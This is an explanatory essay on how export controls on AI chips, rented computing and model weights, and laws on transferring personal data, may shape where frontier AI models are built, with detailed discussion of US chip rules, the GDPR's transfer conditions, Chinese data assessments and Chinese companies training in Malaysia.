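# Do cross-border controls on data, chips and model weights shape where frontier AI is built?

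## What can be stopped at a border when an AI model is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Building one requires data, specialised chips, electricity, money and skilled staff. Few countries have enough of all five, so these inputs cross borders, as do finished models. Governments restrict some of this movement. The European Union limits where companies may send personal data, and China requires some data to stay in the country. The United States uses export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or provide them to certain people. It has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

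Governments defend these rules on grounds of privacy or national security. People disagree about whether the rules also change where companies build frontier AI. Cheap power, rich investors and good researchers also draw companies to a place, and may matter more than any licence.

### What crosses the border, step by step

Developers begin by collecting text, images, code and recordings, partly from the public web and partly from their own users. Copies of these files cross borders mostly over cables, where customs officers don't see them, so a government that wants to stop them has to act on the company that holds the data. Privacy law can forbid the company to send personal data to a country with weaker protection, and a data localisation law can require it to store or process certain data at home. China's rules split the making of a single model between two countries. According to Tom's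 Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, the two Chinese companies train large models on computers leased from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, but have to do any further training on Chinese users' data in China because private data cannot leave the country.

Chips are the easiest thing to stop, because they are physical goods and very few companies make them. Most come from Nvidia, an American firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, decides which chips need a licence by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. The buyer's nationality matters as well as the destination. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for any company whose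 ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Smugglers do get round such rules. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* recounts a late 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training on thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that had gone into China from data centres in Southeast Asia.

Electricity is different because, in practice, training clusters are built where power is available. A cluster can need hundreds of megawatts, according to an estimate in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). The host government can delay a project by refusing a permit or a grid connection, but foreign governments have very little say.

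Once the chips are running, training requires no further shipment. An engineer in Beijing can start and supervise a training run in Malaysia over the internet. This is called remote access to compute (the computing capacity that trains or runs a model). BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country, meaning one that neither imposes the control nor is its target. The November 2026 rule narrows this opening by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing. BIS (2026)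 explained in its press release that companies should not be able to use data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipping the chips.

Training produces the model weights, the numbers that a model learns. Anyone who has the file of weights and the model's design can run the model, and the file is hard to stop at a border. According to MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers*, four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying 80 terabytes of training data in total. They reportedly trained their model on about 300 servers with Nvidia chips that the company had leased in a Malaysian data centre, then flew home with the weights, so no Nvidia chip had to enter China. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the Wall Street Journal dated the trip to March 2025, and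 the Malaysian government said it was checking such reports.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a US export control category for the weights of certain models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Border controls cannot stop the spread of an open-weight model once its developer has posted the weights for anyone to download.

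Most people use AI models through hosted access, sending questions to the developer's servers and getting answers back without ever having the weights themselves. BIS has historically held that no export occurs when a foreigner uses software on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code or licence key. A government can still order a developer to shut foreigners out. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to switch them off for all its customers to comply (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026, *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*).

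### Four meanings of "where"

Where a company builds its AI can mean at least four things: the country where the data centre stands, the country where the developer has its headquarters, the home country of the chips' owner, or the places where people can use the result. When an American company trains a model in its own data centre in Texas, the first three are all the United States. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre and the headquarters are in different countries, and someone else owns the chips.

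ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, plans to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, in hardware costing more than US$2.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarises. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which US rules bar from export to China. ByteDance's supplier, Aolani Cloud, says its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them.

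| Meaning of "where" | Answer for ByteDance's Malaysian chips |
|---|---|
| Site of the data centre | Malaysia |
| Developer's headquarters | China |
| Owner of the chips | Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company with a holding company in the Cayman Islands |
| Users of the result | ByteDance's customers and researchers outside China |

Different governments can control different parts of the same data centre project. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two usual legal grounds. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens on its soil, which gives Malaysia a claim. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for US high-performance chips, to keep them from moving on to other countries. Under the nationality principle, a state has authority over its own citizens and companies abroad, which gives China a claim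 over ByteDance. The site, tenant and landlord are not American, but the chips are. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, treats the nationality of the chip vendor as a level of control separate from territory and from ownership of the data centre. The Malaysian case shows why, because the US licence requirement applies to American chips wherever they are.

Ownership is the least reliable of the four answers. Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, covering about US$13.3 billion of AI computing deals in 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records, with billions in refundable deposits and agreements for Nvidia-based systems and computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The New York Times reported that a Megaspeed subsidiary ran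 Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre of the Malaysian company YTL (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). YTL Power denies helping China obtain the chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). A customer that puts up such large deposits and reserves capacity for years has much of what an owner has, even if someone else holds title to the machines.

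How a developer releases a model can matter more than any border for who uses it. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba releases its Qwen models as open models and that developers outside China have adopted them widely. A single rule can also succeed by one meaning of "where" and fail by another. Apart from smuggling, US controls kept Blackwell chips out of China, but Chinese companies kept using such chips elsewhere.

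### Three proposed effects and a rival view

One claim is that border controls concentrate AI capability in the few countries that already have the chips, cloud companies and leading models. Ballesteros and Lundblad make a version of this argument, saying that no single gatekeeper can easily cut a country off from writing or email, but access to frontier AI often runs through central chokepoints that a government can close overnight. The November 2026 rule could also concentrate capability. Chips for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need a US licence, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the US. Local and Chinese operators in those countries would then face a licensing requirement that American cloud companies do not.

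A second claim is that controls divide safety standards, because a country that cannot get a model cannot test it, and a country that builds its own will probably write its own rules for it. Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, comes closest to making this claim. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) writes that the June cutoff "brands allies as adversaries", and he wants Washington to return to joint safety reviews of leading models through the international network of safety institutes. His main concern is trust in American technology, however, and he does not try to show that standards have already split. He also gives a reason to doubt that concentration will last. By his account, 46 countries are putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, which aim at models, chips or data centres that no foreign government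 can cut off, and the cutoff gives them another reason to continue.

A government that controls something others need also has leverage, because it can ask for something in return, possibly including commitments on AI safety. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that whoever is at the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and cut others off, and TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* finds both powers in the market for compute. Richardson and colleagues see data-centre operators as a source of such leverage. US companies run 48% by value of the non-US projects in their dataset, and Washington could use those companies to keep records, check AI developers' promises and enforce rules in data centres abroad. But each time a government uses its leverage, other countries have more reason to pursue sovereign AI and find suppliers it cannot control.

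The rival view is that money, electricity, talent and an early lead decide where frontier AI is built, and that border rules change little. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* supports part of this view, arguing that a region with a weak grid, scarce water or poor connections faces real barriers to running AI, however good its software. But it also cites export controls as evidence that outsiders can restrict access to compute. Ballesteros and Lundblad, who worry about chokepoints, also say that Europe cannot do without affordable energy, compute, capital and talent. Hwang Se-woong of the Korean news site iNews24, in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026), credits relatively cheap land and electricity with attracting global technology companies' data centres to Malaysia.

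Both accounts may be right about Malaysia. US chip controls would explain why Chinese companies trained abroad at all, and cheap land and power would explain why so many of them picked Malaysia.

### What would count as evidence

AI investment has been rising in many countries at once, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that a rule had an effect. Better evidence would be a change that follows the rule, is larger where the rule is more restrictive, and is not explained by existing trends. Malaysia is an example of how difficult it is to find all three in one case.

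Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times, in a report carried by the Irish Times, that Chinese companies had steadily increased their offshore training after April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China alone. The restriction can at most have sped up the practice, which began under the earlier controls. Aolani was already leasing Nvidia servers in Malaysia to ByteDance in February 2025, and the engineers with the hard drives flew in March.

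The new rule on rented chips offers a better test because it affects some companies more than others. In a second article, Hwang cites a Reuters report that the Singapore data-centre company DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters takes to be ByteDance. Operators that serve American technology companies are much less exposed. If the rule matters, DayOne and companies like it should lose projects and loans while the others keep theirs; if both groups slow down together, the cause is something else. So far there are only forecasts. Within days of the rule, a Johor property consultant told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble finding money, and an unnamed source in Shanghai thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may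 not happen".

Earlier trends are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The first US controls on AI chips came a year later, in 2022. Not all of the money came from companies avoiding those controls. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia, ahead of China and Singapore.

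Evidence on whether cross-border controls shape where frontier AI is built comes from legal texts, counts of data centres and their owners, statistical studies of data rules, the record of chip restrictions since 2022, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. It also comes from older disputes over encryption software, satellites, a recommendation algorithm and personal data.

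## Rules on moving personal data, and what they ask of model developers

Most governments that restrict transfers of personal data abroad allow them on conditions that companies can usually meet with contracts and paperwork. A few governments go further with data localisation laws, and only these laws can have much effect on where the computers are located.

### Europe's conditions for sending data out

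The European Union's conditions for moving personal data abroad are in Chapter V of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. The GDPR applies in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It binds controllers, the companies that decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, the companies that handle the data for them. It also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EEA.

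The GDPR does not define a transfer, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, does in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). A transfer occurs when a company subject to the GDPR discloses personal data to another company that is outside the EEA. Giving someone an account or remote access is enough, according to JD Supra's *Updated EU data transfers guidance*. Alston & Bird's *Finalized guidelines on data transfers explained* (2023) notes that companies in the same group can count as separate companies, so an Irish subsidiary can make a transfer to a parent outside the EEA.

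Articles 44 to 49, reproduced in full in *Chapter V* on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), set out the permitted routes. The simplest is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that another country protects personal data well enough. Data can then go there without further permission. The Commission must consider the country's laws, including public authorities' access to personal data, and whether it has an independent regulator and a way for people to seek redress. It must review each decision at least every four years and can withdraw it. In July 2023, after the EU's top court struck down two earlier arrangements, the Commission adopted a decision for the United States that covers only American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a set of privacy commitments.

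Without an adequacy decision, companies commonly use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that the sender and recipient sign. The contract doesn't need a regulator's approval. But people must still be able to enforce their rights after their data has moved, so the sender has to check that the law in the recipient's country doesn't undermine the contract's protections. A corporate group can instead write binding corporate rules for all its members. This takes longer because a regulator must approve the rules. A member in the EU must also accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU.

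The exceptions in Article 49 are narrow. A company may transfer data if the person explicitly consents after a warning about the risks, or if a contract with that person requires it. The contract exception lets a travel agency send a guest's name to a hotel in Tokyo. A chatbot company would struggle to use that exception for training data, since it can answer a user's question without training on the user's data. As a last resort, a company may transfer data for its "compelling legitimate interests", but only if the transfer isn't repeated and concerns a limited number of people. A training set drawn from millions of users would not qualify.

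### Data that has to stay at home

Russia's Federal Law 242-FZ, in force since September 2015, requires companies that collect personal data from Russian citizens to record and store it first in a database inside Russia. Since July 2025 the law has worded this as an outright ban on using foreign databases at the point of collection. The authorities also enforce the law against foreign websites aimed at Russia, and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked the networking site LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. A company can still send a copy abroad if it notifies Roskomnadzor, which may prohibit the transfer. The law doesn't stop a company from training a model abroad on a copy that it has lawfully exported.

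India's rule on payment data is narrower but stricter. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ordered companies that run payment systems to store full transaction details only in India. Its 2019 guidance lets companies process payments abroad but requires them to delete the foreign copy within a day, so anyone who wants to train a fraud-detection model on the raw records needs chips in India. Companies prove compliance with an audit. In 2021 the bank barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for not complying, and later lifted the bans. India's general data protection act of 2023 does not require storage in India and lets personal data go anywhere except to countries that the government restricts.

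### China's security assessments

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle personal data on a large scale to store it in China. Large exports of personal data must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). For smaller exports, a company can instead sign a standard contract and file it with the regulator, or obtain a certificate from an approved body.

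Under the CAC's 2022 rules, any company that handled the data of more than a million people needed an assessment to export even a few records. In March 2024 the CAC relaxed this by basing the requirement on how much data a company exports instead.

| People whose data the company has sent abroad since 1 January | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, with no sensitive data | No assessment, contract filing or certificate |
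| 100,000 to 1 million, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certificate |
| 1 million or more, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

The 2024 rules also exempt transfers needed for a person's own purchase or booking, many staff records, and foreign data that a company only processes in China. A separate category, "important data", covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy, and exporting it requires an assessment. Since 2024, companies may assume that their data is not in this category unless the authorities have told them that it is or published a notice saying so.

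A company whose chatbot has tens of millions of Chinese users could not send their conversations to a data centre in Malaysia unless the CAC assessed and approved the export. The CAC considers why the company needs the export, how much data is involved, how sensitive it is, and how it will be protected abroad. The law therefore allows private data to leave China with approval, although the usual explanation for why Alibaba and ByteDance do some of their training at home is that it cannot leave. The companies may not expect approval, or may not want to wait for it.

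### The American rule on countries of concern

The United States has no general limit on exporting personal data. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, covers six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It restricts Americans and American companies from making deals that would give one of these countries, or a company or person tied to it, access to sensitive data on more than a set number of Americans within a year. The threshold is 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, 10,000 for health or financial data and 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers such as names and device numbers. The restriction applies even if the names are removed or the files are encrypted.

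The rule bans the sale of such data to a Chinese buyer. It allows a company to hire staff, use suppliers or take investment from the six countries if it meets the federal cybersecurity agency's security requirements, keeps records and arranges audits. An American AI company with an engineer living in Shenzhen would have to meet those requirements before the engineer worked with the health records of 20,000 Americans. If the company sells the data to a buyer in another foreign country, the contract has to forbid resale to the six countries.

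### Training on European chats, step by step

Suppose a Californian company offers a chatbot in Europe through an Irish subsidiary and wants to train its next model on its European users' chats. Whether it may use the chats for training and whether it may send them to California are separate legal questions.

To use the chats, the company needs one of the legal grounds in the GDPR. It could ask for consent, but many users would refuse or ignore the request, so developers usually claim a "legitimate interest". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how regulators should test that claim. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example. The company must also show that no less intrusive method would work and that it uses no more data than it needs. Regulators then weigh the interest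 against the rights of the people concerned, partly by considering whether users could reasonably expect their chats to become training data. Extra safeguards can improve the company's chances, but measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra.

Sensitive data makes the first question harder. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their politics, and the GDPR prohibits processing such information outside a short list of exceptions. In a 2023 ruling on Meta, which the EDPB cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A few messages about depression could therefore, in principle, bring a very large dataset under the prohibition.

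The rules on transfers are easier to apply than the rules on use. The Irish subsidiary and its parent are separate controllers, so handing over the chats is a transfer, and Byrne Wallace Shields' *International Data Transfers* confirms that companies in the same group need a safeguard for it. If the parent has joined the Data Privacy Framework, the companies can rely on the adequacy decision. If not, they sign standard contractual clauses and check the effect of American law. Letting engineers in California log in to read chats stored in Dublin would also be a transfer. If the Californian company had no European subsidiary and collected the chats directly from users, there would be no transfer, because no company in Europe would be sending anything, but the GDPR's rules on use would still apply in full.

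Whether a company may train on personal data usually matters more than whether it may move the data abroad. It can settle the transfer question with a contract between two parts of itself, but its right to train depends on what its users were told and what they wrote, whether the chips are in Ireland or Texas. In June 2024, Meta postponed plans to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator asked it to, and it went ahead in May 2025 after offering users a form for objecting. Moving the training to Europe would not have resolved the dispute, which was about Meta's right to use the posts. Transfers to China are the main exception. The European Commission has made no adequacy decision for China, and a contract may not protect data from the Chinese state, as TikTok found when the Irish regulator fined it in 2025.

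### Why public web text is less affected

Much of the text used in the first and largest stage of training comes from the public web. A developer in California that copies a European web page collects the data directly, so there is no European sender to bind by contract. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, the EU's top court held that a person who put personal data on a web page had not transferred it abroad, even though people in any country could read it. The American rule excludes data that is lawfully available in widely distributed media. China's thresholds count data that a company sends out, and a foreign program's reading of a public Chinese page would not normally count toward them.

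Web text is still subject to the rules on use. The EDPB counts scraped data as "third-party data", meaning data the company did not get from the people concerned, and tells regulators to consider whether those people know the information is online. It also says that a sensitive fact does not lose its protection just because it is on a website.

User, health and financial data differ from web pages because a company collected them from known customers in a known country and does not publish them, so regulators have an obvious company to act against. Governments also set tighter limits on much of this data, such as the 10,000-person thresholds in Chinese and American rules. Transfer rules are therefore a bigger problem for a company building a medical or banking model, or refining a chatbot on real conversations, than for one training a general model on web pages.

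### When the model itself contains personal data

It is unclear whether the weights of a model trained on personal data also count as personal data. The Irish regulator put this question to the EDPB in September 2024 because Europe's regulators had no common position. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July that a language model does not store personal data. The EDPB was more cautious in Opinion 28/2024. It said that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended this, and it cited research in which people had extracted training data from models. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately.

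A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training set or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models fail automatically, such as one trained on a person's voice recordings to imitate them. For others, the developer has to produce evidence, for example about how it filtered the training data and how well the model resisted attacks.

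The Opinion covers processing rather than exports, but its reasoning also affects whether developers can send weights abroad. If a model is anonymous, its weights are not personal data, and the GDPR does not stop a developer in Paris from sending them to any country. The developer could train in Europe on data that it would have trouble exporting, then export the model. If the model is not anonymous, giving the weights to a company outside the EEA is a transfer and requires one of the routes in Chapter V. That would be difficult for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot sign contracts with unknown people who download it. Someone who has the weights can also attack a model in more ways than someone who can only query it, so a model could count as anonymous while it stays on its developer's servers but not once its weights are public. For now this affects few frontier developers,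 because most are American or Chinese and their weights move into Europe rather than out.

The American rule on countries of concern can also apply to AI models. The Justice Department gives the example of a chatbot trained on Americans' health data that can reproduce the data when asked. If the company knows or should know this, selling access to customers in China counts as selling them the data, which can be prohibited even if they can only use a hosted version of the model.

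The EDPB also says that regulators can fine a developer that had no right to use its training data and, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. A company that deploys somebody else's model should check how the developer obtained the data, and check more carefully if the use is risky. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful. A developer outside Europe could therefore break the rules on using personal data and still have a model that European companies can lawfully run.

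### The EU's proposal on AI training

EU governments now want to settle by law much of the question of how personal data may be used. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to several digital laws, known together as the "digital omnibus". The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), but the part on data is still a proposal. Its Article 88c would have confirmed in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and would have given people an unconditional right to object (Council of the EU, 2026, *Presidency discussion note on GDPR*).

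The member states changed their position on this within a few months. Europe's data protection authorities said in February 2026 that they saw no need for the new article, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, slides from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In April the member states opposed it too, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the matter as closed. By September, business groups were complaining in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the Council, which represents the member states, had moved the point into a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88bis.

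Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen explains it, a company could use personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, but would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally, and the company would have to delete any it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. People would have the GDPR's existing right to object, which is weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed because they must give reasons specific to their situation and the company can sometimes refuse.

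The Council's position would also change the rules on pseudonymised data, which has had names removed but could still be linked to a person using extra information. Such data would no longer count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify anyone. This might make it easier to sell European training data to a foreign developer, but not to send it to a foreign cloud company that processes it for the seller, because processors would stay under the GDPR.

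The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, including chats and posts from decades ago. This goes further than the text Cornelißen describes, which keeps the balancing test. But noyb would be right in practice if regulators assumed that the new article had already settled the balance. The group also expects American companies to gain most, because few European companies have as much data or money, and expects European data held on foreign platforms to flow to AI providers in the US or China. Noyb gives no figures for this prediction, though it is consistent with how little Chapter V does to keep data in Europe.

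Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both may be correct, since the German objections reported by Rudl and Cornelißen concern trade secrets, cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment. Negotiations on the final law cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. In early October the camps in the Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

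## Rules on chips, rented computing and model weights

European privacy law lets a company send most personal data abroad once it has signed the required contract. Exporters of advanced AI chips need permission from the US government, which for years refused sales to China by default. The United States has revised its chip controls almost every year since October 2022, and has also tried to control rented computing and model weights.

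### How a chip comes under control

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor citizens, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Chips usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so TPP is about the same at either length. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip since 2023, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, compared with the 2022 threshold of 4,800.

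The 2022 rule had a second condition, that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia avoided the rule by making the H800 for Chinese customers, with the H100's TPP but slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped that condition and added a test of performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The test stops buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many small chips.

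Data-centre chips now fall in the strictest class if their TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A second class covers less powerful chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters can sell these to China if they notify BIS and it doesn't object. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly missed both classes. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence anyway, which it could do without changing the thresholds.

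In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rules on some of the stronger chips. It now considers export applications for China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the newer B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, does not. Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The think tank CNAS (2026) assumed that 85% of the two million H200s sold had gone to American customers, which would let China buy up to 850,000.

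### Chips made outside the United States

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The United States claims authority over these chips through its foreign direct product rules, which cover goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in plants that depend on equipment derived from it. Almost every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, so a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia can need a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this authority to more chip-making machines built abroad and put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

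Since October 2023, a buyer anywhere in the world has also needed a licence if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) points out that this kind of test would treat the Swedish carmaker Volvo as a Chinese company, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of it.

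### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of its term, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in an attempt to control which countries could host the largest AI clusters. BIS argued that every advanced model or large cluster outside the United States adds some risk of theft or diversion, even in an allied country. It also accepted that American developers may need clusters abroad, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. The rule therefore required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, but relaxed the requirement by country.

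The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy without a licence after certifying that they would follow the rules. Ten EU members were on this list, but Poland, Portugal and Austria were in a middle group with India, Malaysia and most of the world. BIS limited this group's purchases. BIS still presumed that it would refuse licences for China and the other arms-embargoed countries.

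BIS stated the limits in TPP. Dividing them by the H100's TPP gives round numbers of chips, which suggests that officials set the limits by counting in H100s.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, with no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country from 2025 to 2027, under ordinary licences | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
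| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The limits for approved companies were meant to keep their clusters about a year behind the size needed for the most advanced models. A government could double its country's allocation by promising to protect the chips.

Companies from the allied group could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing in the allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. These quotas are the most direct attempt in any US rule so far to decide where AI companies build.

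The Diffusion Rule also created the first American export control on model weights, under a new classification, ECCN 4E091. It covered only closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempted any that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. Developers could not send the controlled weights to arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies with headquarters in the allied group could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. The control put no new restrictions on hosted access.

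BIS also used the weights control to reach rented computing, which its rules did not otherwise cover. If a Chinese company trained a large model on an American provider's machines and then took the weights home, that would be an export of the weights. The rule presumed that certain rentals would end in such an export, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. A provider that ignored this risk could be liable for helping to break the law. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask customers whether they meant to export the model.

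### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would repeal the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had warned that it would push countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes, while its supporters thought only strict limits could preserve the American lead in compute. The rule never took practical effect, so neither view was tested.

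The announcement left two gaps. First, Chinese companies could again rent computing with few restrictions. BIS partly addressed this by stating that chips used to train a model may need a licence if the exporter knows that the model could help arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The second gap concerned chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the section of the regulations containing the 2023 headquarters test, so exporters could argue that the test was no longer in force either. BIS rejected this reading in its guidance of 31 May 2026. By then the gap had existed for a year, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been sold this way. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

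The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had meanwhile questioned whether BIS could drop the Diffusion Rule by press release, in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 12 May 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the GAO found that it could not yet review the planned repeal because it was not a final action. But it found that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, since it suspended licensing and reporting duties for everyone. Agencies must submit a rule to Congress before it can take effect, and BIS had not done so. Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still the law. A later administration might penalise exporters for relying on the announcement, since the government has five years to bring a case.

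BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide authority over foreign-made chips and an exception for companies that manufacture or store them, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the replacement. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

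The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI chips "SI semiconductors" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. The term does not imply that any model surpasses humans.

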